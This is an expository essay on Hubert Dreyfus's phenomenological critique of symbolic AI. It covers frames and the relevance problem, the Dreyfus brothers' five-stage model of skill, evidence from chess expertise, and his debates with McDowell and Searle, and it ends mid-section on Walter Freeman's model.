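# Hubert Dreyfus on why embodied skill resists formalization

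## What did Dreyfus think rules and stored facts leave out?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at MIT in the 1960s and later at the University of California, Berkeley. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that everyday intelligence is mostly bodily skill, and that people do not exercise this skill by applying rules to stored facts. He argued this against artificial intelligence researchers for about four decades.

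The dispute started in Dreyfus's classroom. Philip Brey recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001) that students told Dreyfus the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which hired Dreyfus to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dreyfus concluded that their programs solved certain kinds of problems but gave no insight into intelligence. RAND released his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections. Dreyfus published a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

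### The symbol-system hypothesis and four claims about skill

Newell and Simon had seen that the strings of bits inside a computer can stand for anything, not just numbers. If they stand for objects and their features, a program can serve as a set of rules for deriving further facts about those objects. A machine that works this way is a physical symbol system. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay by Dreyfus and his brother, quotes Newell and Simon's hypothesis that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" here means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. The rules are formal. Brey explains that a program handles the symbol "dog" by its form alone,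 and the meaning of the word plays no direct part.

A single intelligent creature that did not work by symbols would refute the claim that intelligence requires them. The claim that symbols are sufficient for intelligence is harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed program was too small or badly organized. Dreyfus attacked the first claim by describing what people do, and the second by arguing that a store of facts and rules gives a program no way to find the facts that matter. He also had to answer a defence that he called "what else could it be". Newell and Simon admitted that their main evidence was the lack of any specific rival account of how intelligent behaviour comes about.

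Phenomenology is the careful description of experience as it is lived, before any theory of what causes it. A representation is a state in a mind, brain or machine that stands for something else and can be correct or mistaken about it. Formalization means stating a skill as explicit rules over features that one can identify without knowing the situation. In chess, material balance is such a feature, because anyone can count the pieces on each side without understanding the game. Dreyfus points out in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the enlarged edition of his book, that judging whether White is overextended does require knowing the situation, since the same advanced pieces are a weakness under one long-range strategy but not if White is attacking the king.

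Four claims about skill are easy to run together, and Dreyfus did not hold all of them:

- *Experts do not consciously follow rules.* Dreyfus held this. His opponents could accept it too, since they placed the rules below awareness.
- *Nothing in experts represents their goals.* He held this about absorbed coping, his term for skilled activity that goes well without deliberation or attention to oneself. He did not extend it to planning or to working out a problem.
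- *No theory made of rules captures their skill.* He held this about everyday skill, provided "rules" means rules over features that are identifiable apart from the situation.
- *No computer could have their skill.* He did not hold this as a matter of principle. In the 1992 introduction Dreyfus says that no one has produced a "negative proof" against symbolic AI, though he also sees no reason to think it could ever succeed.

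Dreyfus can deny that rules capture a skill and still allow that a computer might have it, because he distinguishes describing behaviour by laws from explaining it by rules that the agent uses. Planets move in accordance with differential equations without solving them. A cyclist keeps upright by riding a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so that at twice the speed the curves are a quarter as sharp. She is certainly not following that formula consciously, and Dreyfus sees no reason to suppose that she follows it unconsciously. The formula describes what she accomplishes, but not what goes on in her brain or mind as she does it.

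Newell and Simon offered their programs as psychology, so they needed the rules to be the ones people use. Other AI researchers, including Marvin Minsky, needed only the weaker claim that some set of rules describes all orderly behaviour and that a machine can run those rules, whatever happens inside people. Alan Turing had supported this weaker position by remarking that we cannot easily convince ourselves that there are no complete "laws of behaviour". Dreyfus replied that the phrase is ambiguous. If it means the physics and chemistry of the body, then presumably there are such laws, and a computer could in principle solve the equations for a nervous system. But that computer would be processing information about chemical concentrations, not about hammers or horses. The AI researchers of the day wanted a program whose data stood for facts about the world. The success of physics gives no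 assurance that such a program can reproduce what people do, just as the fact that a boat obeys physical laws does not imply that it works by manipulating symbols.

Dreyfus made the point more concretely decades later, in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). He adopted the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain responds to smells, and he accepted that a digital computer can model the succession of brain states involved. A longer version of the essay from the same year explains that a computer can simulate brain states without containing symbols for features of the world. Such a machine would not be a counterexample to his view because, although it ran on a computer, it would not be a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense.

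His remaining doubts about machines were practical, and he sometimes expressed them more strongly than his arguments support. The book cites a calculation by H. J. Bremermann that no system can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass, and suggests that physics might therefore rule out simulating a brain. Bremermann was writing about search problems that grow exponentially, and Dreyfus gives no reason to think simulating neurons is such a problem. In 2007 Dreyfus gave a different reason for doubt. He argued that a simulated brain would also need a model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures and cultural background, and he thought detailed models of human bodies and brains had no chance of being realized.

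### The hammer and the "function" label

Dreyfus drew on Heidegger to explain what a store of facts leaves out. Heidegger held that our basic relation to the world is involvement in familiar surroundings, which he called being-in-the-world, and that thinking about objects comes later. In his stock example, a carpenter who is hammering well meets the hammer as ready-to-hand, Heidegger's term for a thing in smooth use. If she stops to look at it, it becomes present-at-hand, an object with properties such as weight and shape. Dreyfus came to read this contrast quite radically. He thought Heidegger, at his best, would deny that a hammer lying in a drawer is ready-to-hand at all. On this reading, someone absorbed in leaving a room experiences going out but not the door.

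Using a tool smoothly depends on a background. A hammer, for example, goes with nails and boards, the purpose of building something, the trade of carpentry, and the skill of swinging it. The carpenter does not recite any of this to herself. On Dreyfus and Dreyfus's reading, it is part of how she has been brought up to live, and she need not hold it as a set of beliefs.

Minsky's approach to common sense was to collect a few million facts, including facts about what objects are for. A program would store a hammer's physical description and label its function as hammering. Heidegger had already argued, in another setting, that if you begin with bare objects and attach values to them, the values are just more bare facts, and you still lack the relations to nails, building and skill that make something a hammer.

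Dreyfus develops the point with the example of chairs. Suppose a program identifies a chair as "something one can sit on". That description also fits saddles, thrones and toilets, so the program would need a great many more facts. Chairs suit creatures who get tired and whose knees bend the way ours do. They also suit people who work and eat at tables, which people in traditional Japan did not do. People also know how to sit in a rocking chair and how to get out of a beanbag, and they sit differently at a job interview and in a bar. Dreyfus thinks that anyone listing all this is trying to write down know-how as if it were information.

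Leibniz thought practical skill could be put into a theory, writing that practice is "at bottom just another theory", only more complicated. Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, likewise treated the everyday background as a vast system of beliefs that a philosopher could in principle make explicit. He worked at it for about twenty-five years, found that each object drew in more of the surrounding world, and ended by calling the task infinite. Dreyfus saw Minsky beginning the same attempt. Husserl's failure to finish and a decade of stalled programs are evidence that the task is difficult, but they do not prove it impossible. Similarly, the hammer and the chair show that a function label is too little, but not that every larger collection of labels would be. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that he had long been unable to justify his suspicion that facts and rules could not represent background skill,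 and that his brother's account of the stages by which people acquire skills had supplied the missing argument.

### Choosing the right frame

Dreyfus's second argument was that even a program with millions of stored facts has to find the few that matter in the current situation. This is the relevance problem. One version of it, the frame problem, concerns what to update after a change. If someone moves a table, for example, the program has to determine which of its stored facts about the room still hold.

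Minsky proposed to organize the facts in advance. A frame, in his sense, is a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. Its top level lists what is always true of such a situation. Below that are slots for the particulars, already filled with default values that the program keeps unless it has information to the contrary. With the party frame in place, the program can leave most of its memory alone. Dreyfus objected that a system of frames "isn't in a situation", and his argument goes like this:

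1. The party frame helps only if the program applies it at a party.
2. The program must therefore recognize that the current situation is a party, using what it can detect.
3. What it can detect is open to several readings. A cake and a group of children might belong to a party, a school fair or a bakery.
4. To settle the reading, the program has to know which details count in this setting. On Minsky's scheme, knowledge about what counts in a setting is stored in a frame.
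5. So the program needs another frame to select the party frame, and it must select that one too.

Brey illustrates the problem with the word "hot", which can mean high in temperature or sharp in taste. A rule might tell the program to choose the second meaning if the text is about spicy food. But such a text can also mention a hot plate, so the program needs another rule for the exceptions.

Dreyfus presented the regress as obvious in 2007, but his earlier treatment was more careful. There he accepted that a programmer could coherently stop it by having the machine respond directly to inputs that need no interpretation, such as a hole in a punched card or a point of light in a camera image, and building everything else up from those. He objected that parties and conversations do not break down into such elements, and he said plainly that a full refutation would have to show this. The regress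 is therefore one half of a dilemma. Either there is always a further rule for applying the rules, or some basic features mean the same in every context. Dreyfus, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, holds that people escape this dilemma because at some point the interpretation is simply evident, given what they are doing.

The regress argument applies to programs that select what is relevant by consulting an explicit rule. Minsky's frames work this way, as do Roger Schank's scripts, which store stereotyped sequences of events. The argument may not apply to systems that don't select what is relevant in a separate step. Training a neural network adjusts the strengths of many connections until inputs lead to suitable outputs, so the network doesn't have to choose a rule to consult. It may still respond to the wrong things, but not because of the regress.

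### Betting on a horse

Dreyfus used the example of racetrack betting longer than any other. Someone placing a bet usually considers the horse's age and past performance, the jockey and the competition. Dreyfus allows that a machine restricted to these facts might do better than an average handicapper, the person who judges the horses' chances. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Human handicappers do not know everything, but they can see that such a fact matters when they come across it.

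To match them, the program would need to store veterinary medicine, the effects of quarrels with employers, and much else. It would then need a way to find the relevant facts. Programmers could tag each fact in advance with the uses it might have. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who elaborates the example by supposing that the jockey's mother died yesterday. People often do less than their best after a bereavement, but nobody storing that generalization would think to tag it "horse racing", because it bears on endlessly many things. The program could also search by topic, but Taylor remarks that a search on men and horses would bring up everything about centaurs. If the program instead tested each fact for its effect on the race, it would never finish, and if it skipped some facts to save time, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered.

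Taylor's handicapper wants to pick a winner and has a general sense of a race as a strenuous effort that can go wrong in many ways, so the name stands out when he reads the obituaries, without his searching for it. On this account, having the concern already involves seeing the situation in a certain light. He doesn't first have the concern and then look for facts relevant to it.

I find no mechanism in this,

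 a critic may say, and the critic would be right: it describes what successful noticing is like. Dreyfus knew that more was needed. In 2007 Dreyfus conceded that the handicapper's ability "seems magical" so long as anything in experience can be relevant to anything else. His answer was that past dealings change how things look, so that a relevant change draws a response directly. He calls this felt pull towards a particular response a solicitation. In a classroom that gets too warm, the windows solicit us to open them, while the chalk dust in the corners goes unnoticed. Freeman's model was supposed to show how a brain could do this.

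The classroom is an easy case because everyone in it has been in many classrooms. A handicapper who has never met an allergic horse has no such experience with goldenrod. In the longer version of the 2007 essay, Dreyfus admits that the handicapper must then stop and deliberate. This seems to bring back the relevance problem, because someone who deliberates about pollen and horses is reasoning with facts and has to bring the right ones to mind. Dreyfus can still say that something caught the handicapper's attention before the deliberation began, without a search through a list of facts.

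### Robots that keep no model of the world

By the late 1980s some researchers at MIT had given up stored descriptions, which raised the question of whether they had met Dreyfus's objection. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that continually consulted their sensors and had no internal model of their surroundings to update when something moved. Dreyfus called this an important advance but thought it left the relevance problem unsolved. The robots responded to a small, fixed set of features, much as ants do, and they did not learn. Brooks had already determined what could be relevant when he chose what their sensors would detect.

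Phil Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, drew on Heidegger more openly. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi classified things by their role in the current action rather than tracking each block as an object with properties, so different blocks could fill the same role at different times. Dreyfus said that Agre had in one respect understood readiness-to-hand better than he had, because Dreyfus had thought of it as a class of equipment, while Agre treated it purely as what a thing is for. But Pengi still followed a rule to kick when a block with a given role came close. The programmers had fixed the roles and responses in advance, and nothing that happened in one game changed what was relevant in the next.

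Dreyfus's objection to both projects is largely about learning. By his own account, people too respond only to certain kinds of change, the kinds that have mattered to them before. But unlike Brooks's robots, people keep changing what they respond to, and how, as they gain experience. An engineer could try to build a machine that does the same.

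## Do experts follow rules they no longer notice?

Hubert Dreyfus completed his argument with an account of skill from his brother Stuart, an operations researcher at Berkeley. In this account, an adult who learns a skill by instruction passes through five stages, from novice to expert. The brothers accept that a novice follows rules, much as a computer runs a program, but deny that an expert does.

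### From rules to responses

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, follows a driver and a chess player through the stages. An instructor picks out features that the novice can recognize without experience of the task, and gives rules for acting on them. The driver watches the speedometer and shifts to second gear when the needle reaches ten miles an hour. The chess player learns a numerical value for each type of piece and exchanges pieces whenever she will capture more than she loses. If she finds no such exchange, she tries to control the centre, which another rule defines. Novices act entirely by rules, and the chess player is slow because she has to remember them all and their order of priority.

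An advanced beginner has seen enough real cases to recognize things that nobody could have defined for her beforehand. The driver hears that the engine is racing or straining, and shifts gears by sound as well as speed. The chess player starts to see a weakened king's side or a strong pawn structure. Both still act on maxims, such as "attack a weakened king's side", but it takes experience to tell when a maxim applies. So even at this stage, the maxims are not the kind of rules that formalization requires.

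By the next stage, competence, the learner notices more than she can handle. She copes by choosing a plan, which tells her what she can ignore. Nobody can tell her the right plan for every situation, so she has to choose without being sure. A driver leaving the freeway on a curved ramp considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, and decides that he is going too fast. He then chooses whether to ease off the accelerator, take his foot off it or brake. He is relieved if he gets round the curve and shaken if he starts to skid. A competent chess player decides that her opponent's king is vulnerable and attacks, ignoring the weaknesses this creates in her own position, and feels sick to her stomach if she is wrong.

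Dreyfus thinks these feelings help the learner progress. A novice whose move fails can blame the rule, but someone who chose the plan herself feels responsible. He holds that if she is emotionally involved, good and bad experiences strengthen the responses that worked and inhibit the others. He thinks a learner who stays detached eventually stops improving. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment that separates the effect of caring from the effect of practice, and people who care about a skill presumably practise it more.

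A proficient performer sees at once what matters and what to aim for, but still has to work out how to achieve it. On a wet road, the driver realizes intuitively that he is approaching a curve dangerously fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. The chess player, now a master, sees that she should attack, then calculates the best way to do it. Dreyfus says the goal becomes obvious before the action does because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of responding to it, so the responses take more experience to learn.

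The expert has enough experience to distinguish situations that look alike to the proficient performer but call for different actions. An expert driver slows down correctly on the off-ramp without comparing alternatives, and usually without noticing that he has done anything. An expert chess player, meaning an international master or grandmaster, has a compelling sense of the best move.

### Unconscious rules

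The description shows only that experts do not experience themselves using rules, which does not prove that they use none. Experience is often a poor guide to what the brain is doing. For example, people see depth without noticing how their brains compare the images from their two eyes. An expert's brain might similarly apply the old rules, or better ones, too fast for her to notice.

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) concede that the view that experts follow rules they no longer notice is "not provably mistaken", but they find it exceedingly implausible. They point to the speed and ease with which experts act. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, had also failed to match real experts in fields where one can check the results. Artificial neural networks had begun to do some intelligent things, though well below expert level, and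 no one could interpret the process as applying a theory of the subject. An expert who goes back to her old rules also becomes halting and clumsy.

These arguments vary a lot in strength. Speed rules out a slow, conscious process, but not a fast, unconscious one. The beginner's clumsiness may just mean that the beginner's rules were crude, or that applying any rule consciously takes time. The failure of expert systems counted against the rules that engineers had managed to write down, and in chess programmed rules soon did better. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which searched ahead and scored positions by features its programmers had chosen, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. It examined vastly more positions than a person can, so its victory does not show that grandmasters think that way. The neural networks help the brothers most, because they answer the "what else could it be" defence by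 showing that skill is possible without such rules, although they do not show whether people rely on rules or work as the networks do.

The brothers do give the novice's rules a lasting role. Two neural networks trained on the same cases can respond quite differently to new ones, whereas human experts mostly agree. The brothers suggest that experts agree because they started from similar lessons, so that later experience modified brains that were already somewhat alike. The early rules would then help explain how an expert came to respond as she does, even though her brain no longer applies them.

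Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who studies chess players, argues that experts have unconscious rules, some of which were never conscious. According to his *Three Views on Expertise* (2017), players store "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that they perceive as units, and learn to associate them with actions. This creates "productions", which pair a condition with an action, such as "if a line is open, put a rook on it". Some productions start as explicit advice and become automatic with practice, while others form directly from patterns the player has seen. The theory is specific enough to run as a computer program. For example, it sets the time to learn a new chunk at about 8 seconds.

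Gobet's account sounds a lot like Dreyfus's, in which the expert also sees a type of situation and responds. They disagree over whether the situation breaks down into parts. Gobet's chunks consist of particular pieces in particular places, which a machine can identify without understanding the game. If enough chunks could account for a grandmaster's intuition, a theory made of rules would capture the skill, and it would also predict that the grandmaster couldn't state the rules. Dreyfus thinks experts respond to the whole position, but a player's sense of taking in the whole board at once is compatible with both accounts.

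### What chess players do when they have time, and when they don't

Dreyfus's main evidence from chess is that excellent players can move every 5 to 10 seconds, or faster, without playing seriously worse. At that speed, he argues, they must rely almost entirely on intuition. He adds an estimate, without giving a source, that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. Herbert Simon and William Chase published a similar figure in 1973, but they were estimating how many familiar clusters of pieces a master knows, not types of whole position. If Dreyfus's number comes from their work, it fits Gobet's theory at least as well as Dreyfus's.

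Researchers disagree about how much worse chess players get when they hurry. Gobet and Simon looked at Kasparov's results when he played several opponents at once, which left him less time for each move. His performance fell from a rating of about 2,750 to 2,646, a drop they called slight. Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues replied that it would have taken the best player in the world down to about sixtieth place.

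The brothers also ran their own test, which they describe in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own, which the brothers took to show that he could play well with his analytical mind almost fully occupied. But this was an informal test of one player, and adding numbers may not occupy the abilities that chess calculation uses. Pertti Saariluoma and Virpi Kalakoski found that a more visual task, counting the corners of block letters, does make people play worse.

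Experts clearly do calculate when they have more time. In a study first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud as they chose a move, and found that they worked through sequences of moves and replies. Gobet cites several later studies with the same result, and in 2018 he accused the Dreyfus brothers of ignoring this evidence and claiming that experts do not search at all.

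Stuart Dreyfus replied that he and his brother had never denied that experts deliberate. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, point out that *Mind over Machine* has a section on how experts do so. The brothers explain there that a master who senses an opportunity looks at sequences of moves and then judges the resulting positions intuitively. Their slogan that experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions" applied only when things were proceeding normally. Stuart had also discussed de Groot in 1982, quoting his remark that a master immediately knows in which direction to search.

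The reply is fair on one point, since Gobet was wrong to say that the theory excludes search. But the brothers invited the misreading. In a passage Gobet quotes, the same book says that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving" and consists in reflecting critically on intuitions. Hubert later wrote that "the enemy of expertise is thought". How much the calculation contributes is still disputed. Stuart thought it was not crucial because masters play well at ten seconds a move, but whether that follows depends on how one reads results like Kasparov's.

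The philosopher Barbara Montero wondered whether chess players deliberate even in very fast games. In Oxford University Press' *How fast can you think?*, she describes asking four strong players to think aloud during games in which each side had one minute for all its moves, or a second and a half per move in a forty-move game. The players doubted they could do it, but they talked rapidly and almost without a break, considering particular moves and the likely replies. They beat slightly weaker opponents and lost to slightly stronger ones, and all felt they had played at least as well as usual.

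So conscious deliberation can be much faster than Dreyfus assumed. But Montero does not report silent games for comparison, so talking may have prompted some of the thoughts it was meant to reveal. Only one of the four players was an international master. The others were masters, whom Dreyfus counts as proficient and therefore expects to calculate. That second defence would not work against de Groot, whose subjects included grandmasters.

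An eye-tracking experiment gives a more general reason to be careful with what players report. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave chess experts a position with a familiar solution and a better, unusual one. The players found the familiar solution and, when asked for a better one, said they were looking for it, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had. If experts can be wrong about what they are looking for, Montero's players might be wrong about how they chose their moves, and Dreyfus's experts might be wrong that they did not deliberate.

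Another approach is to test whether a player's first idea is her best. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) showed 92 players four chess positions. For each one, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. They kept their first move in only 37.3% of cases, and first moves were not significantly better than those listed later. Stronger players tended to list more alternatives, though the researchers had predicted fewer.

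Most of these players were not experts by Dreyfus's standards, so this result is weaker evidence against him than it may seem. The researchers deliberately recruited players below the level of an earlier study, with official ratings averaging under 2,000, and he would call many of them competent. In that earlier study, Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues tested 34 players, including a group of grandmasters. The first move did tend to be better than the later ones, and time pressure did not noticeably reduce the quality of the best players' choices. Together the results suggest that first ideas become more trustworthy as players improve, as the brothers' stages imply. They do not show what produces the first idea, and Gobet's productions would predict the same pattern.

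### McDowell and the second baseman

Chess players can say something about their reasons, but Dreyfus thought that most everyday skill involves no concepts. From 2005 he argued about this with the philosopher John McDowell, who had claimed in *Mind and World* (1994) that perception already involves the conceptual abilities people use in thinking. Dreyfus used the name "Myth of the Mental" for the view that everything intelligible is conceptual.

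At the start of their debate, Dreyfus mistakenly assumed that McDowell's concepts had to be general, and objected that a skilled person responds to the particular situation. McDowell answered that his concepts can be specific to a situation. In *Response to McDowell* (2007), Dreyfus accepts the correction but says that a real disagreement remains. A carpenter who notices that a hammer is too heavy for the job is using a concept of the kind McDowell means, but when the hammering is going well, Dreyfus says, she does not take the hammer *as* anything.

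McDowell claims that a person's capacity for concepts and self-awareness is at work even when she isn't attending to what she is doing, so that there is always an "I do" in her action. He does not claim that carpenters think about their hammers while the work is going well. Dreyfus replies that having a capacity does not mean it is always at work. Sean Kelly makes a similar point in an analogy that Gehrman and Schwenkler quote in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*: a child may think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. Similarly, people find an intention whenever they attend to what they are doing, but that does not mean the intention was there before they attended to it.

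Dreyfus argues that in full absorption there is no self in the experience, not even an implicit one. He cites Jean-Paul Sartre's description of running after a streetcar with no "I" present, and a grandmaster who said that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes makes a move before he can take in the position. But the grandmaster might have been playing a move he had prepared while waiting. And the conceptual capacities John McDowell attributes to experts, like unconscious rules, are supposed to operate unnoticed, so failing to notice them is weak evidence that they are absent. Dreyfus makes a better argument when he says McDowell needs to give some positive reason to think they are operating.

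A different kind of evidence seemed to come from Chuck Knoblauch, an outstanding second baseman for the New York Yankees who began to throw wildly to first base. According to Dreyfus, he could still make difficult plays that left him no time to think, but his easy throws went wrong. Dreyfus concluded that Knoblauch had ruined his throwing by becoming mindful of it.

McDowell suggested a narrower explanation, that Knoblauch had stopped simply throwing the ball to first base and had started trying to control the separate movements of the throw. That kind of attention can wreck a skill, but this doesn't show that the skill was free of concepts when it worked. A pianist who starts to think about each finger may stumble even if she knows what piece she is playing. Dreyfus said in his 2007 response that this account of Knoblauch convinced him. He still worried that ordinary monitoring, even noticing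 that things are going well, is enough to break the flow and worsen performance. Montero's talkative chess players are some evidence against this, at least for chess. The diagnosis of Knoblauch is a guess, since the causes of such sudden collapses in throwing are poorly understood.

### Is chess a fair example?

Much of this argument is about chess, which is odd because Dreyfus's claims are about bodily skill. In 2002 he introduced chess as an example of an intellectual skill, in contrast to driving. He and his brother Stuart had written in 1992 that basic biological needs and desires play little or no role in chess. Stuart had also treated chess as a special case because a position is objective and complete, so a player can judge an imagined future position just as well as the one in front of her. A driver cannot examine the next bend in this way.

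Chess suits rules and calculation unusually well, so if grandmasters could do without them, that would be a good reason to think drivers and carpenters can too. Grandmasters do calculate, but that is a much weaker reason to think drivers do.

The chess evidence bears most directly on Dreyfus's claim that experts do not consciously follow rules. Calculating moves is not quite the same as following a rule, but Montero and the chess master C. D. A. Evans argue that experts do both. Their example is a plan in the Queen's Gambit for which players know that White's queen's rook belongs on b1 rather than c1. Dreyfus can accommodate such cases only by limiting his claim to moments when the expert isn't deliberating.

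We don't yet know whether any theory made of rules could capture the skill. Gobet's theory is a serious candidate for chess, but even if it succeeded there, similar rules might not capture driving. None of the evidence suggests that a computer could not have these skills, and the Dreyfus brothers had already said they saw no theoretical obstacle to a neural network acquiring skill at chess. Chess also does little to test whether experts represent their goals, because Dreyfus would agree that a player planning an attack has a goal in mind. When he denies that skilled action requires this, he is thinking of cases more like a tennis player returning a fast ball.

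## Can an action have a goal that the mind does not represent?

A tennis player returning a fast serve has practised the stroke thousands of times and wants the ball to land in the opposite court. Dreyfus denied that her brain stores what she learned in practice or represents what she is now trying to do, though it seems natural to say that it does both. He drew on two ideas from Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945): the intentional arc, which concerns learning, and maximal grip, which concerns action.

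### How learning changes what we see

In the 2002 paper, Dreyfus describes the intentional arc as a feedback loop. A learner responds to a situation, and if the result is unsatisfactory, she comes to notice differences between situations that used to look alike. Each then draws a different response from her. Her learning changes how the world looks to her, so she does not have to add a stored memory to what she sees. For example, a city's streets look different to her once she has learned her way around.

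Dreyfus contrasts this with Husserl's account. Husserl thought that seeing one side of an object reminds someone of similar things she has seen, so she expects its other side to be like theirs. Merleau-Ponty objected that similarity cannot explain this expectation, because any two things are alike in countless ways. The front of a white house resembles other houses, but also a chalk cliff and a sheet of paper. To be reminded only of houses, she must already see it as a house, so the memories cannot explain why she sees it as one.

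This is the relevance problem again, applied to memory. It is a good argument against the idea that similarity alone picks out the right memories, but not against the idea that the brain's structure already determines which similarities count. Dreyfus's own account needs the brain to have such a structure. He compares learning to training an artificial neural network, which then treats similar inputs alike without retrieving any earlier case. One might still call the network's changed connections a record of the past, even though the network never looks anything up in them.

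### The soldier who could not point to his nose

Merleau-Ponty introduced the intentional arc while discussing Johann Schneider, a German soldier with a brain injury from the First World War, whom Adhémar Gelb and Kurt Goldstein had studied. Schneider could grasp his nose when asked, but could not point to it. Webber explains in *Doing without representation* (2002) that Dreyfus took this as evidence that the grasping did not depend on a representation of where the nose was. If it had, Schneider should have been able to use that representation to point to his nose too.

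Merleau-Ponty meant more by the arc than a loop between perception and skill. He wrote that it projects around us our past, our future, our human setting, and "our physical, ideological and moral situation". Dreyfus quotes these last words in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* but leaves them out in 2002. Merleau-Ponty added that the arc unites the senses, intelligence and movement, and that it goes slack in illness. Schneider made wallets for a living, so he had kept at least one practical skill. He had much more trouble with situations that were merely possible. He went out walking only to run errands, and he did not recognize Goldstein's house when he passed it on his way somewhere else. If the arc is what had gone slack in Schneider, it must be more than the loop Dreyfus describes, since much of that loop seems to have survived.

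Thybo Jensen (2009), in *Motor intentionality and the case of Schneider*, finds an ambiguity in Merleau-Ponty's account of "motor intentionality", the body's way of being directed at things through movement. Merleau-Ponty uses Schneider both to show motor intentionality surviving when other abilities fail and to show what happens when it is damaged. Jensen thinks the second use fits the original case reports better, which makes Schneider's grasping a poor example of healthy coping. Jensen also says that Dreyfus credits Schneider with perceiving stable sizes and shapes, although Schneider could not recognize either by sight.

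### The picture, the swing and the soap bubble

Merleau-Ponty illustrates maximal grip with a picture in a gallery. People drift towards the best distance for seeing it, where both the whole and the details are clear, without working out what that distance is. Dreyfus thinks skilled action is like this too. A beginner at tennis tries to watch the ball and keep her racket perpendicular to the court. An expert playing well feels her arm go up and move to the right place, as if to complete a pattern made up of the court, her opponent and the approaching ball. She senses whether she is getting closer to completing it, but she could not say what the completed pattern would be.

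Merleau-Ponty uses a soap bubble to answer the objection that a person could sense she was getting closer to a target only if something in her already knew it. A bubble starts as a misshapen film, and each bit of soap responds only to the forces next to it. The film becomes a sphere, although nothing in it represents a sphere and the final shape plays no part in causing the movement.

The bubble shows that a process can reach a definite end without representing it. But unlike a bubble that bursts, a player who hits the ball into the net has made a mistake. Dreyfus has to explain what makes one outcome a success for the player, and he answers that she feels tension when things are off and relief as they improve. Yet a stroke can feel right and still go out, so the feeling seems to be about something and capable of being wrong about it. This is so even if the feeling doesn't describe the goal,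 just as the word "warmer" doesn't describe where someone has hidden a thimble.

Dreyfus also gives an example that does not depend on how skill feels. Flight instructors taught beginners a rule for the order in which to look at their instruments, and believed they followed it themselves. When Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flights, they found that the order varied with the situation and did not seem to follow any rule. Dreyfus concludes that the instructors could not have had the goal of scanning in that order, because they did not know what the order was. His argument is convincing about the order, but the order is only a means. The instructors may still have represented what they were looking for, such as whether the aircraft was level.

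### Searle and the electrode

Dreyfus developed his view of action largely in opposition to John Searle, his colleague at Berkeley. Masís (2019) recounts in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen* that the two organized joint seminars and that Searle, like Dreyfus, thought all representation depends on a "background" of capacities that do not represent anything. They began to fall out when Dreyfus presented Searle as a Husserlian philosopher.

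Dreyfus and Searle both accept that an action has conditions of satisfaction, the conditions under which it succeeds. A return of serve, for example, succeeds if the ball lands in. On Dreyfus's reading, Searle also requires the agent to have these conditions in mind as a goal or, if the goal is unconscious, to be able to entertain it consciously. Dreyfus rejects this requirement for absorbed coping. An onlooker can say what would make the stroke a success, and the player would agree if she thought about it, but she does not need to have it in mind.

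They also disagree about what people experience as causing their movements. Searle asks what distinguishes moving one's arm from having it moved by an electrode in the brain. His answer is that in the first case one experiences one's intention as causing the movement. Dreyfus thinks this overlooks a third possibility. The player in flow feels the situation drawing the stroke out of her, which is passive in a way, but nothing is forcing her. He says that a movement in flow counts as an action on two conditions:

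1. The agent can stop if she wills to.
2. The pattern that she and her situation form together causes the movement, so that she experiences the situation as drawing the appropriate action out of her.

When she is still learning, or when something interrupts her, Dreyfus thinks Searle's account is correct.

Cappuccio and Wheeler, in *Ground-Level Intelligence*, describe utilization behaviour, a disorder in which a patient may see a bed in someone else's house and compulsively start making it. The situation draws the action out of him, but he seems to lack the control that Dreyfus's first condition requires. That control depends on being able to will something else, so on this account only a creature capable of deliberate action can act in flow. This is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's view that people share basic coping with animals.

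Searle can also reply that he never meant what Dreyfus attributes to him. In *Intentionality* (1983) he explained that by "representation" he did not mean a picture or sentence in the head, and that he could replace the word with talk of conditions of satisfaction. If representing a goal requires only such conditions, Dreyfus has already accepted that skilled action involves it. Sean Kelly (2005), who studied with both men and tried to mediate, found that they agreed about other things, such as the independent existence of the universe, but thought they might really conflict over how to analyse these conditions. It might help to distinguish, as Dreyfus does in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, between conditions of success, which specify what the outcome must be, and conditions of improvement, which only make some movements better than others. The player could be sensitive to conditions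 of improvement without representing conditions of success.

### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus needed a brain mechanism that could steer someone towards a goal without representing it. He found one in Walter Freeman's model of smell in rabbits. As Dreyfus presents it in 2007, the model works like this:

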